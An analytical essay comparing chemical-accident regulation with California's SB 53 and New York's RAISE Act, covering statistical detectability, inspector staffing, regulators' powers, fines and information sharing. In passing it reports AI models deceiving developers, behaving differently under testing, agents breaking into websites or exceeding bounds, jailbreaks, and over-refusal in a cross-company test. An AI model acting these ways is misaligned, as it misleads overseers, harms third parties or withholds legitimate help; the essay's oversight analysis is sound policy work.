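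Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that the figures predate the core provisions of the 2024 rule. It reports 335 accidents with effects beyond the site over the same decade, about $540 million in damage a year, and repeated accidents at some facilities.

The objection about dates holds for the 2024 rule, since earlier figures can't show whether it would help, but not for the EPA's claim, which is about the older rules. The main weakness of that claim is that the fall in accidents could have had other causes. The fall is probably too large to be luck. If accidents happen independently of one another, chance would typically move the difference between two such years by about 15, and the actual difference was 66. But plants may have closed, produced less or installed better equipment for commercial reasons. Because the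 RMP is a federal rule, there are no states without it to show how many accidents would have happened anyway.

In 2013, 17 years after it issued the rule, the EPA considered evaluating whether RMP inspections changed what plants did and made accidents rarer. Its *OSWER Risk Management Program Evaluation Scoping Project* concluded that the programme was "not ready for evaluation". Officials could link inspection records to accident records for 80% of facilities, and the inspection records went back only to 2007. They could have looked for an association between inspections and accidents, but neither database reliably showed whether a plant had adopted safer practices. Follow-up inspections would have been the best evidence, but very few plants had ever had one.

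Missing evidence can count against a rule later. One aim of EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) is to remove burdens where no specific data show that the current rule has reduced accidental releases or would do so. An agency that never collects such data can make this argument about almost any safety rule. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could face the same argument, and their supporters will find it harder to answer than supporters of the current chemical rule do.

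### Why ten companies are too few

*Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, on the EPA's rules for toxic air pollution, cites two obstacles that earlier researchers met when they tried to judge a rule after the fact. Detailed data were scarce, and it was difficult to estimate credibly what would have happened without the rule. Bennear could deal with both because she had three things that the AI laws don't offer: many plants, a mixture of covered and uncovered ones, and annual counts of releases from every reporting plant.

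With thousands of plants, one factory's bad year hardly affects the average, though a few large sites can still distort it. In the raw averages, plants in states that had adopted programmes before 1990 looked dirtier afterwards, and Bui traced this to 15 of her 7,157 factories. She could correct for those 15 because she had data on the other 7,142. A researcher studying five to ten AI developers, all of them unusual, can't set one aside so easily.

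There is also no comparison group for the developers. A factory in a state without a planning law could fairly be compared with a similar factory in Massachusetts. Every leading American developer, by contrast, does business in California, and SB 53 took effect for all of them on the same day. The developers exempt from the heavier duties have less revenue or smaller models, so they differ from the covered companies in the ways that affect risk. A company that adopts a safety practice because of California's law will probably use it everywhere, which is good for safety but leaves no group unaffected by the law.

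The third shortage is of incidents. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, which everybody hopes will stay rare. An article in The Regulatory Review about a National Academies report makes the general point that rules against rare catastrophes are inherently difficult to assess.

When incidents are rare, chance can hide a law's effect on their number. Suppose a law cuts the yearly number of incidents from *a* to *b*, and a researcher counts incidents for *T* years before the law and *T* years after. The expected difference between the counts is (*a* − *b*)*T*. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate in each period, chance will typically shift that difference by the square root of (*a* + *b*)*T*.

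The researcher also needs a standard of proof. A common one allows a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the assumed size. To meet it, the expected difference must be 2.8 times as large as the typical effect of chance (1.96 for the first condition plus 0.84 for the second). Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and solving for *T* gives:

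*T* = 7.84(*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

If incidents fall by 30%, from 100 a year to 70, the periods before and after the law must each last about 1.5 years. If they fall by 30% from 2 a year to 1.4, each period must last about 74 years. For any 30% fall, the length of each period in years is about 148 divided by the yearly number of incidents before the law. With 147 accidents a year, as under the RMP in 2014, one year before the law and one year after would be enough.

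| Incidents a year before the law | Years needed in each period for a 30% fall | For a 50% fall | For a 90% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 74 | 24 | 5.3 |

Two incidents a year is an assumption for illustration, and California has yet to publish a count. The table suggests that a very large effect could be detected within a decade even with very few incidents, although the formula becomes rough when the expected count after the law is close to zero. Laws seldom have effects that large. An effect the size of Bennear's 30% would be a good outcome, but it would take decades to detect.

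The assumptions are also generous. Conditions in frontier AI will not hold steady for 74 years, or even for two. Models are becoming more capable and more people are using them, and either change could affect the number of incidents more than a law does. Incidents may also come in clusters, since one flaw can affect several products at once. This would increase chance variation and lengthen the periods needed.

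An even more basic difficulty is the lack of a baseline. The federal register existed before most of the state planning laws that Bennear studied, and it covered plants in every state. SB 53, however, created the duty to report AI incidents at the same time as the duty to have a framework, so no comparable official count exists for the years before 2026. The number of recorded incidents can therefore only rise at first, whatever happens to safety.

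### Counting near misses

Disasters are too rare to count, so regulators could count near misses, which are events that might have led to a disaster. If ten developers together recorded 100 near misses a year, the formula would again give about 1.5 years for each period.

Counting near misses would improve the statistics, but near misses are informative only if they share causes with the disasters they stand in for. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) discusses offshore oil platforms, where regulators try to prevent both everyday injuries and explosions. Reducing injuries during drilling or helicopter transport may have little discernible effect on the risk of an explosion, which arises from a combination of other factors. Similarly, a developer could halve the number of times its models ignore an instruction without reducing the risk that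 its model weights are stolen.

Near misses are also easy to overlook, so the number recorded depends on how carefully a developer looks. Suppose a developer has 40 near misses in one year and reports the 20% that its monitoring catches, which is 8. The next year it improves both its models and its monitoring, so it has 28 near misses and catches and reports half of them, which is 14. Reports have risen by 75% even though near misses have fallen by 30%. A regulator who treated the rise in reports as a sign of failure would punish the developer for improving, and other developers would learn to look less carefully.

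A company can partly correct for the near misses it fails to detect by planting test cases, staged examples of the behaviour it wants to catch, and measuring what share its monitoring finds. Dividing the recorded near misses by that share gives an estimate of the true number, provided that real cases are about as easy to spot as staged ones. The company should then divide by the amount of use, because a model that does ten times as much work has ten times as many chances to go wrong. Neither state requires such figures. The only kind of near miss that both laws define, a model deceiving its developer, is too narrow to produce a hundred events a year.

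### Following companies and comparing them

Another approach is to study what the law changed inside one company instead of measuring averages. If a developer postponed a release by three weeks, an investigator would look for dated records of who made the decision and why. If the company had planned the delay before the law existed, the law did not cause it. If the minutes show that managers wanted to release the model and stopped because their published framework required another test, that is good evidence that the law caused the delay. One well-documented case like this would disprove the view that frameworks never affect decisions.

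Such work would be helped by the justifications that developers must publish for framework changes and the unredacted copies they must keep. The minutes and emails that would settle the question remain private unless they are released through a lawsuit, by a whistleblower or by the company itself, and a company will be more willing to release those that make it look good.

Close study of one firm can also miss effects that happen elsewhere. Stavins and Miller's team traced the spread of a cleaner process for making chlorine between 1976 and 2001 and found that few existing plants had switched to it. Most of the change came from new plants opening and old ones closing. Environmental regulation had sped up the closures by reducing industrial customers' demand for chlorine. A researcher who studied only one surviving plant over those years might have concluded that regulation had no effect on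 technology.

Comparing several companies reduces this danger. In a structured comparison, researchers ask the same questions about each case and choose cases that differ in a revealing way. They might compare developers that had detailed safety frameworks before 2026 with developers that wrote their first one because of SB 53. If only the second group changed its testing, that would suggest the law mainly raises standards at developers that were behind. Researchers could also compare what a start-up does before and after it crosses the revenue threshold and its heavier duties begin.

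The National Academies took roughly this approach, using case studies of pipelines and offshore oil in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway. The committee looked at the hazard, the structure of the industry (including whether it had a few large firms or many small ones) and the capacity of the regulator. It concluded that these circumstances matter so much that general claims about one type of rule can mislead. That conclusion is useful, but it doesn't estimate the size of a rule's effect, as a finding like "releases fell by 30%" would. Ten companies differ in far more than ten ways, so several explanations will usually fit any pattern found among them.

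### Checking whether companies keep their promises

Compliance is the easiest thing to measure. If each of ten developers makes 40 checkable commitments, such as running a named test before every release, an auditor has 400 items to examine each year. A fall in broken commitments from 80 to 40 would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the commitments were independent. They aren't fully independent, because one understaffed safety team may miss a dozen deadlines, but 400 items are still a much better sample than two incidents a year.

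Companies can raise the share of promises they keep by promising less, so an auditor would also have to grade how demanding each framework is and report that grade next to the share. Some promises are also hard to check. *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation* gives "safety culture" as an example of a goal that is hard to put into operation, and notes that nobody can quantify a rule's effect on an outcome that nobody can measure.

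Keeping a promise reduces risk only if the promised action works. Stavins and Miller expect planning laws to be most useful where more planning effort leads to less risk. That link needs separate evidence for AI, as it did for chemicals, where researchers could check that source-reduction projects were followed by lower releases.

Researchers can gather that evidence for some AI safeguards, because they can repeat an experiment thousands of times without waiting for an accident. If a company promises in its framework to filter out requests for help with biological weapons, independent testers can attack the model with and without the filter and count how often they succeed. An auditor can then check whether the company switched the filter on. Together, the two results would provide good evidence about that safeguard, but much weaker evidence about a threat the testers hadn't thought of or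 a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

Measuring whether these laws work requires records, and the EPA's experience is a reason to start keeping them early. The EPA team recommended in 2013 that the agency check the data plants submitted, add fields that reliably capture changes in behaviour, and consider inspecting a small group of plants more often. This was a large job because the agency had thousands of facilities and 17 years of incomplete records. California and New York could ask ten companies for the same kinds of information from the first year.

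## How closely can a regulator watch each firm?

In 2013 the EPA had 45 inspectors to cover the 11,057 plants in its Risk Management Program, or 246 plants for each inspector. The agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reported these figures in *Improvements Needed in EPA Training and Oversight for Risk Management Program Inspections* (2013). From fiscal 2010 to 2012, the EPA expected its regional offices to inspect 5% of plants a year, an average of one visit per plant every 20 years. Its target for fiscal 2013 was 4%, or one visit every 25 years. If inspectors picked 4% of plants at random each year, two-thirds of plants would go a decade without an inspection.

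The target of inspecting 5% of plants a year meant about 553 inspections, or one a month for each inspector. Each inspection involved background research, a site visit and a written report. At that pace, the EPA would have needed 900 inspectors to visit every plant once a year.

### Which plants get a visit

An agency with too few inspectors can still send them to the most dangerous sites, but for several years the EPA did this badly. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Improve Implementation of the Risk Management Program* (2009) examined 493 sites under the EPA's direct oversight that the agency had classed as high-risk. By the end of 2007, more than eight years after plants filed their first plans, the EPA had never inspected or audited 296 of them. At 151 of those, a worst-case accident could affect 100,000 people or more. Accident data suggested that the uninspected high-risk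 sites were more than five times as likely to have an accident as uninspected lower-risk sites.

The same review breaks the 493 high-risk sites down by EPA region, which allows a small natural test of how the number of sites affects scrutiny. Six of the ten regions had 31 or fewer high-risk sites each, 116 in all, and had inspected 77% of them. The other four regions had 377 in all and had inspected 29%. The region around Texas and Louisiana had inspected 28 of its 185 high-risk sites, or 15%. The mid-Atlantic region had inspected fewer sites, 22, but that was 96% of the 23 it had.

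These percentages understate oversight in a few states. California, Louisiana and Nevada ran their own accident-prevention programmes alongside the federal one, and the inspector general left their visits out of the totals. EPA staff said that California had carried out more than 4,900 inspections, and that Nevada reviewed every facility in its programme at least once every five years. The nine states and five local bodies that had formally taken over the federal programme had visited over 70% of their plants, against 26% for the EPA. These agencies averaged about 150 plants each, while EPA regions averaged more than 1,100.

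The EPA also had trouble finding out which plants the rule covered because there were thousands of them. The inspector general searched other chemical records for five states and found 48 facilities that held large amounts of regulated chemicals but had not filed a risk plan. Ten of them had reported more than 100,000 pounds of ammonia on site, ten times the threshold. A state can also miss an AI developer, but it is unlikely to miss that many because its law covers only a few.

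After the 2009 review, the EPA told its regions to raise the share of inspections at high-risk plants to 10% in fiscal 2010 and 25% in each of the next two years. The overall inspection rate has hardly changed. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, a page on the agency's campaign against chemical accidents, reports 472 compliance-monitoring activities in fiscal 2025, equivalent to just under 4% of 12,000 plants. The rate of Risk Management Program inspections must be lower, since the 472 include work under two other laws and the General Duty Clause.

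### Staff for ten developers

New York's regulator for frontier AI is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday). The RAISE Act takes effect a little over three months later.

The office has money to hire more. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for the act at $10.4 million, covering computer systems and staff, and adds that the governor's administration had not given a final headcount. It is the only source for the figure, so the following estimate is rough. If half the money goes on staff and each person costs $200,000 a year with benefits and overheads, the office can employ 26 people. With five to ten large developers to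 oversee, that is 2.6 to 5.2 people per developer. In 2013, the EPA had 0.004 inspectors per plant. Even if DIGIT hires only half as many people as estimated, each developer will get hundreds of times as much staff attention as a chemical plant.

The comparison makes New York look somewhat better staffed than it is, because the EPA figure counts only inspectors and the New York figure counts all staff. DIGIT will also have other work. EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, a press release from the governor, describes it as a central authority for digital safety in general that will "first focus" on large frontier developers. If it later takes on social media and children's apps, its 26 people will have much less time for each frontier developer.

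The RAISE Act requires the Department of Financial Services to divide the cost of the scheme among the large developers in "pro rata shares", but does not define the basis for those shares. With ten developers and equal shares, a $10.4 million budget would cost each developer $1.04 million a year, slightly more than New York's maximum fine for a first violation. Charging developers should make it easier for the office to grow, since extra staff need not cost taxpayers anything, but an office funded by ten companies may be less independent of them than one funded by thousands.

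The attorney general, Letitia James, will bring the main lawsuits, not DIGIT. She announced a dedicated AI team on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she had chosen its leader, Cristy Phillips, and was still hiring. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. Its lawyers will also handle companion chatbots, intimate images, data breaches and advertisements with synthetic performers, so only part of their time will go to frontier developers.

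California similarly divides the work between the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general. SB 53 does not charge developers for the cost, so the emergency office, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, must fund its AI work from the ordinary state budget. This makes it harder to recruit specialists.

In the European Union, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff, or about 7 to 20 for each of the 5 to 15 companies they had in mind. The whole AI Office had only about 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on research funding and industrial policy.

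### Who can look inside

A large staff is of little use if it can only read what companies choose to send. The EPA Office of Inspector General reports that, according to EPA guidance, nobody can fully determine whether a plant complies without verifying its plan on site or independently. EPA inspectors may enter a site, read maintenance records, question employees and start enforcement proceedings.

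New York's office, DIGIT, has no comparable power. No clause in the RAISE Act lets it inspect a developer's premises, test a model or see the full version of a redacted framework. DIGIT must review the incident reports it receives. Each large developer must name three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving the state's inquiries, but the act does not specify what the company must answer.

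MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original bill would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol. The legislature dropped this provision when it aligned the act with California's. Developers must still keep the unredacted text, so an investigator who gets a legal order could obtain it. The attorneys general of both states can demand documents when they investigate unlawful business conduct, but they will usually need a reason to open an investigation, whereas an EPA inspector can visit a plant because it is due for inspection.

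DIGIT could narrow the gap through its rules. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, contrasts DIGIT's broad rulemaking authority with the position in California, where the agency in charge has no such authority. The RAISE Act mentions several things DIGIT may consider requiring, including information about what happened after an incident and delivery of frameworks to DIGIT. These are all documents, so a rule that compelled a developer to open its offices or hand over a model for testing would go well beyond them, and a developer would have a good chance of persuading a court that DIGIT had exceeded its authority.

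The European AI Office has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It can request documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using the model's programming interface or source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

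| Regulator | Demand documents | Inspect a site or test a model | Make binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, for chemical plants | Yes | Can enter and inspect sites | Yes |
| New York's DIGIT | Reports listed in the act, and more if it adopts rules | No express power | Yes |
| New York attorney general | In an investigation or lawsuit | No express power | No |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Only the reports listed in SB 53 | No express power | No general power |
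| California attorney general | In an investigation or lawsuit | No express power | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Can evaluate models | Through the European Commission |

A New York official may have a hundredth as many organisations to oversee as an EPA inspector and still know less about what happens inside each one. The official can read every framework published in a year and compare it with the previous year's. An EPA inspector visits a plant only once in 25 years, but can check during that visit whether the relief valve works.

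States could at least pool what they receive. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and exempts these transfers from public-records requests. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would spare a second state from collecting the same summary from the same company, but it would not verify that the summary was accurate.

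### Does more attention change what firms do?

The best evidence on how closely a regulator watches each firm comes from banking. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 regional districts, each with its own staff. A medium-sized bank may be among the largest in one district, while a bank of the same size ranks much lower in another. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used records of supervisors' working hours to show that the largest banks in a district get more attention, even after controlling for size, complexity and risk.

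They then matched these top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. Both groups faced the same rules, so the rules can't explain the difference. A bank's rank could still matter in other ways, for example if the largest bank in a region is more prominent locally and its managers are more cautious about their reputation, but this comparison is much better than simply comparing large banks with small ones.

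The study supports the case for laws that cover few firms, but every bank in it already had supervisors who could examine its books, give it a confidential rating and press it to change. The study therefore measures the effect of spending more hours using strong powers. It can't show that extra hours would work for an office whose main power is to receive summaries. Its findings apply better to the EU's AI Office than to either American state's office.

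Contra Costa County, east of San Francisco, is a closer match in subject. It has several oil refineries and chemical plants close together. After a series of accidents in the 1990s, the county adopted an Industrial Safety Ordinance that took effect in 1999, and the city of Richmond later adopted a nearly identical one. The ordinances cover fewer than ten sites. In addition to the federal rules, they require plants to investigate the root causes of major accidents, study how human error could contribute to them, and consider inherently safer designs. County engineers audit each plant about every three years, and the plants pay fees towards the cost. At that rate, a refinery can expect about eight audits in 25 years, compared with one visit under the EPA's 4% target.

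The county reports that serious accidents have become less frequent since the ordinance began. This is weak evidence by itself because there are so few plants, just as incident counts are uninformative for ten AI developers. Refineries elsewhere also changed their practices over the same years.

Two accidents show what regular audits can miss. In August 2012 a corroded pipe at Chevron's Richmond refinery ruptured and caught fire, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board found that Chevron's own specialists had for years recommended inspecting pipes like this one more closely or replacing them, and that managers had not acted. County engineers had audited the refinery, but an audit samples a plant's systems and can easily pass over one length of pipe. In November 2022 the refinery in Martinez released more than 20 tons of dust from a processing unit over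 the surrounding neighbourhood. The refinery should have alerted the county's health officials but did not, and they learned of the release only later.

The county could respond to each case in detail because it knew the plants and had few of them. It strengthened its ordinance after the Chevron fire, and after the Martinez release it commissioned an independent investigation and an audit of the refinery's safety culture. An agency with 11,000 plants can rarely give one of them this much time. Close supervision in Contra Costa has probably made accidents less likely, and it has made the follow-up more thorough. But it has not prevented failures that a company's own staff had already noticed or failed to report.

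### What a million dollars deters

In the usual economic account of deterrence, a company that cares only about money breaks a rule whenever its gain is larger than the expected penalty. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, where *p* is the probability that the state detects and punishes the violation and *F* is the penalty.

A law that covers few firms can raise *p* because the regulator can give each firm more attention. But *p* can't rise above 1, so the expected penalty can't exceed the fine. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in every 26 minutes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million every 90 seconds.

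Suppose a framework requires one more safety test, which would delay a release by three weeks and cost the company $30 million in profit. Even if the state were certain to catch a company that skipped the test, a $1 million fine would recover only a thirtieth of the gain. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be $30 million if detection were certain, and $300 million if the chance of detection were one in ten.

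The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. A 5% chance of a fine that large gives an expected penalty of $30 million, enough to cancel the gain in the example.

Chemical plants are rarely inspected but face heavy potential penalties. The Clean Air Act allows a civil penalty of more than $100,000 a day for each violation, so a violation that lasts a year could in theory cost over $36 million. Even with a 4% chance of a visit, the expected penalty would be about $1.5 million, which is more than California's maximum for a single violation, even if the state were certain to detect it. The real deterrent is much smaller, because settlements are usually far below the legal limit and an inspector who visits may miss the problem. But the EPA does use its powers, and it concluded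 237 enforcement cases in fiscal 2025 under its chemical-accident campaign. That is about one for every two monitoring activities that year, though many of the cases must have begun with earlier visits.

The maximum penalty under the AI laws depends on how courts count violations. If a company skips a required test for 20 models, a court could treat that as one violation or as 20. The penalty for 20 violations would be up to $20 million in California and up to $58 million in New York, where repeat violations carry higher penalties. New York's RAISE Act does not define what counts as one violation, so lawyers in the first case will have good reason to argue about it.

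The probability of detection also varies with the kind of promise. Anyone with a web browser can see that a developer has no framework on its site or has released a model without a report, so *p* is close to 1 for these violations however few people the regulator employs. But only a developer's employees know whether it ran a promised test before using a model internally, and the state will normally find out only if one of them speaks.

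New York's attorney general issued an alert asking people at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. California's SB 53 also encourages such reports by protecting whistleblowers. Relying on tips may be the cheapest way to scrutinize ten companies. A few lawyers could follow up every credible tip about ten developers, while the EPA would struggle to do the same for 12,000 plants.

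These calculations leave out the harm a public lawsuit could do to a developer's reputation. That harm may be small if customers have no better alternative, and nobody can reliably estimate how much it deters developers until a state wins a case.

### Complaints under SB 53

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from outside government. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as having high capability in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at that level against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for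 long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

Making the complaint did not require an inspector, because the framework and the report on the model were both public and a small group could compare them in a few days. Resolving it is harder, because a court would have to decide what an ambiguous sentence in the framework meant, and then whether the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI has most of the evidence on the second point. An attorney general could demand it, but the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's reports, has no express power to do so.

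Attorneys general have been more willing to act under older laws. Many states have sued AI companies over harmful conversations with chatbots, and a few have filed or are considering cases about AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites. According to Legal 500, the states have generally relied on broad consumer-protection statutes in these cases. The New York attorney general has also pointed to the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a way to act against hacking.

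This preference makes legal sense because consumer-protection law has decades of precedent and doesn't require a state to prove how much computing power went into a model. Under SB 53, an agent's intrusion that injures nobody may not count as a critical safety incident. A quiet first year for SB 53 is therefore poor evidence of whether developers have kept their promises. Attorneys general often investigate without announcing it, and incident reports are confidential, so the public will learn about some of the state's activity late or never.

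### Headcount or expertise?

One objection to all these ratios is that they measure staff numbers rather than expertise. Adding staff who don't understand a model won't improve its supervision, and people who do understand it can earn several times a civil servant's salary at the companies they would be supervising.

The record on chemical plants partly supports the objection. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that 15 of the agency's 45 inspectors had received their credentials without documents showing that they had completed the minimum training. Six of their 12 supervisors had not met the minimum requirements. Inspection reports generally did not explain how far inspectors had examined each part of a plant's safety programme, and at the two inspections the reviewers attended, inspectors did only limited checks on what the plant was doing. Doubling the number of inspectors would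 have produced more inspections of this kind. The EPA had by then begun to offer specialised courses, including one for refinery inspectors.

But a lack of expertise was a smaller problem for the EPA than a lack of staff. Even 45 perfectly trained people would have had 246 plants each. For AI, expertise is the bigger problem. Suppose a thorough review of one new model takes two specialists six weeks, and developers release 20 new models a year. Five full-time people could do the resulting 240 person-weeks of work. New York can afford to hire five people, but it may not find five who could tell whether a developer's tests for biological-weapons risk were any good.

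DIGIT's first appointments suggest an emphasis on legal expertise instead. Its first employee, Mark Gilman, was general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a company that sells security and compliance software. Phillips was a special counsel in the attorney general's office, and her unit was advertising for attorneys. Lawyers are the right people to set up a registry, write rules and compare a company's conduct with its written commitments, but they can't judge on their own whether a safeguard works.

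New York plans to get that knowledge partly from a university. Governor Hochul's office (2026) announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University in January, with $30 million from donors and $25 million from the state. The Paypers reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. A university can offer researchers freedom to publish and equipment that a small state office could not justify buying. The centre can test any model on the market by buying access to it. It will need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, because the state has no express power to require access.

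The Department of Financial Services has also built a specialist team before. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, told legislators that the department had tripled the staff of its virtual-currency team under her leadership, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. She was describing her own record, but the growth and the penalties are concrete. They suggest that a state regulator can recruit staff to oversee a new and well-paid industry, given several years and steady funding.

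That team supervises companies that the department licenses and examines. Its staff can learn how the companies work by examining them, and they get better with each examination. DIGIT's staff will have to learn mostly from published frameworks, confidential summaries and whatever developers agree to show them. Experts are also harder to recruit when they can't see the systems they are supposed to assess. Limited access is therefore the main constraint on New York and California, and it makes their shortage of expertise worse. Either legislature could ease it with a short amendment allowing the state, or an evaluator it appointed, to test a covered model and read the unredacted framework. With ten developers, the state could examine all of them every year.

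## How do firms learn from one another when there are thousands of them, and when there are ten?

Many Massachusetts plants lacked the expertise to write a good toxics plan, so the 1989 act set up two bodies to help them. The Office of Technical Assistance, a state agency, sends engineers to plants for free. With narrow exceptions, it doesn't share what they see with state inspectors, so a manager can ask about a leaking solvent bath without prompting a fine. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute, at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, trains the planners who certify plans and runs a laboratory that looks for safer chemicals. The covered plants pay for much of this through yearly fees.

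The laboratory helps plants learn from each other's trials. A metalworking shop that wants to stop using a toxic degreaser sends in some greasy parts. Technicians test several water-based cleaners on them and enter the results for that grease and metal in a public database. Another shop with the same problem can then start with the two or three best candidates.

The institute also ran joint projects. In the 2000s, when the EU was about to ban lead from most electronics, the institute brought together New England companies that made components, assembled circuit boards or bought the finished products. They built and tested boards with lead-free solder and shared the results, so no company had to pay for all the tests.

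Plant managers can learn about accidents from pooled records. Every plan filed under the Risk Management Program lists the site's accidents over the previous five years, and the EPA collects these histories in one database. When the first plans arrived in 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania could examine about 15,000 plants at once. Fewer than one in ten had had a reportable accident, so most managers had no serious accident of their own to learn from. They could use the database to learn what had gone wrong elsewhere, most often with ammonia and chlorine.

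The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Chevron fire in Richmond, studies single accidents in much greater depth. It can't fine anyone, and Congress barred the use of its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to hide things from it. Its reports name the plant and set out the sequence of failures. The board also compares accidents, and in 2002 it published a study of 167 serious ones in which chemicals had reacted out of control. More than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's standard nor the EPA's rule covered, a pattern no plant could have found in its own records.

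Plants don't always use what others have learned. Three years before the Chevron fire, the oil industry had published guidance on the kind of corrosion that ruptured the pipe, and Chevron's own specialists knew about it. Bui also found that the benefits of educational outreach faded over the years, so advice may not keep working after it is given.

### Why numbers help

Suppose a certain valve fails dangerously once every 1,000 years, on average, at any one plant. Ten plants would have about one failure a century, while 12,000 plants would have about 12 a year. With 12,000 plants, an investigator could say after two or three years which conditions the failures had in common.

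Having more plants also makes it more likely that one of them will find a better method. If each plant has a 2% chance of finding a much safer process, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with ten plants and almost 100% with 500. These figures assume that the plants search independently, and the other plants benefit only if somebody passes the discovery on.

A plant can usually find another willing to share what it has learned, because most plants aren't direct rivals. A town waterworks loses nothing by telling another town how it stores chlorine. Even two metalworking shops with the same customers compete on price and quality, and neither is likely to win an order because of the degreaser it uses.

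AI developers have more trials to learn from than these figures suggest, because they can repeat a safety test as often as they like. Near misses may be plentiful too. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of September's news, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which AI agents had exceeded bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. But ten developers can't supply hundreds of independent approaches to the same problem.

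The ten AI companies do have one practical advantage over the plants, because their safety teams can all meet in one room. Twelve thousand plants are too many for that, so they need an institute, a database or an investigator to pass lessons between them. Researchers also carry knowledge from one AI company to another when they change jobs, and courts in California, where most of the leading developers are based, won't enforce agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor.

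### What developers share now

Developers learn from one another most openly through the documents they publish. A safety team can read a rival's framework and system cards, see which dangers the rival tests for, and copy a test the team had not thought of. How much the team learns depends on how much the rival chose to include. The New York State Senate complains in the findings that introduce the RAISE Act that not all developers provide information that is "consistent and sufficient". Some of the most useful details can't be published, because a precise account of how testers got past a model's biological-weapons safeguards would also help an attacker.

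Developers can exchange such details through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers three kinds of information:

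- vulnerabilities, such as a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, such as the methods of a group trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or act on its own.

The members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or repair a safeguard. A company can't lawfully use a rival's report of a new capability to build a better product, although the rival would find it hard to prove that the company had done so.

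The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under their information-sharing agreement. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate biology and security work or an attack. It says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it doesn't describe any, and no outsider has checked. The agreement is good evidence that rivals can share attacks that threaten all of them, but much weaker evidence that they share their own mistakes.

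xAI, one of the five companies that probably count as large frontier developers, is not a member. In an industry of thousands, one absent plant would hardly matter. Here it may be a fifth of the group. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership.

Rivals have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that two Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than Claude with simulated requests for help with harmful tasks. Each company thus learned how its models failed on tests it had not designed.

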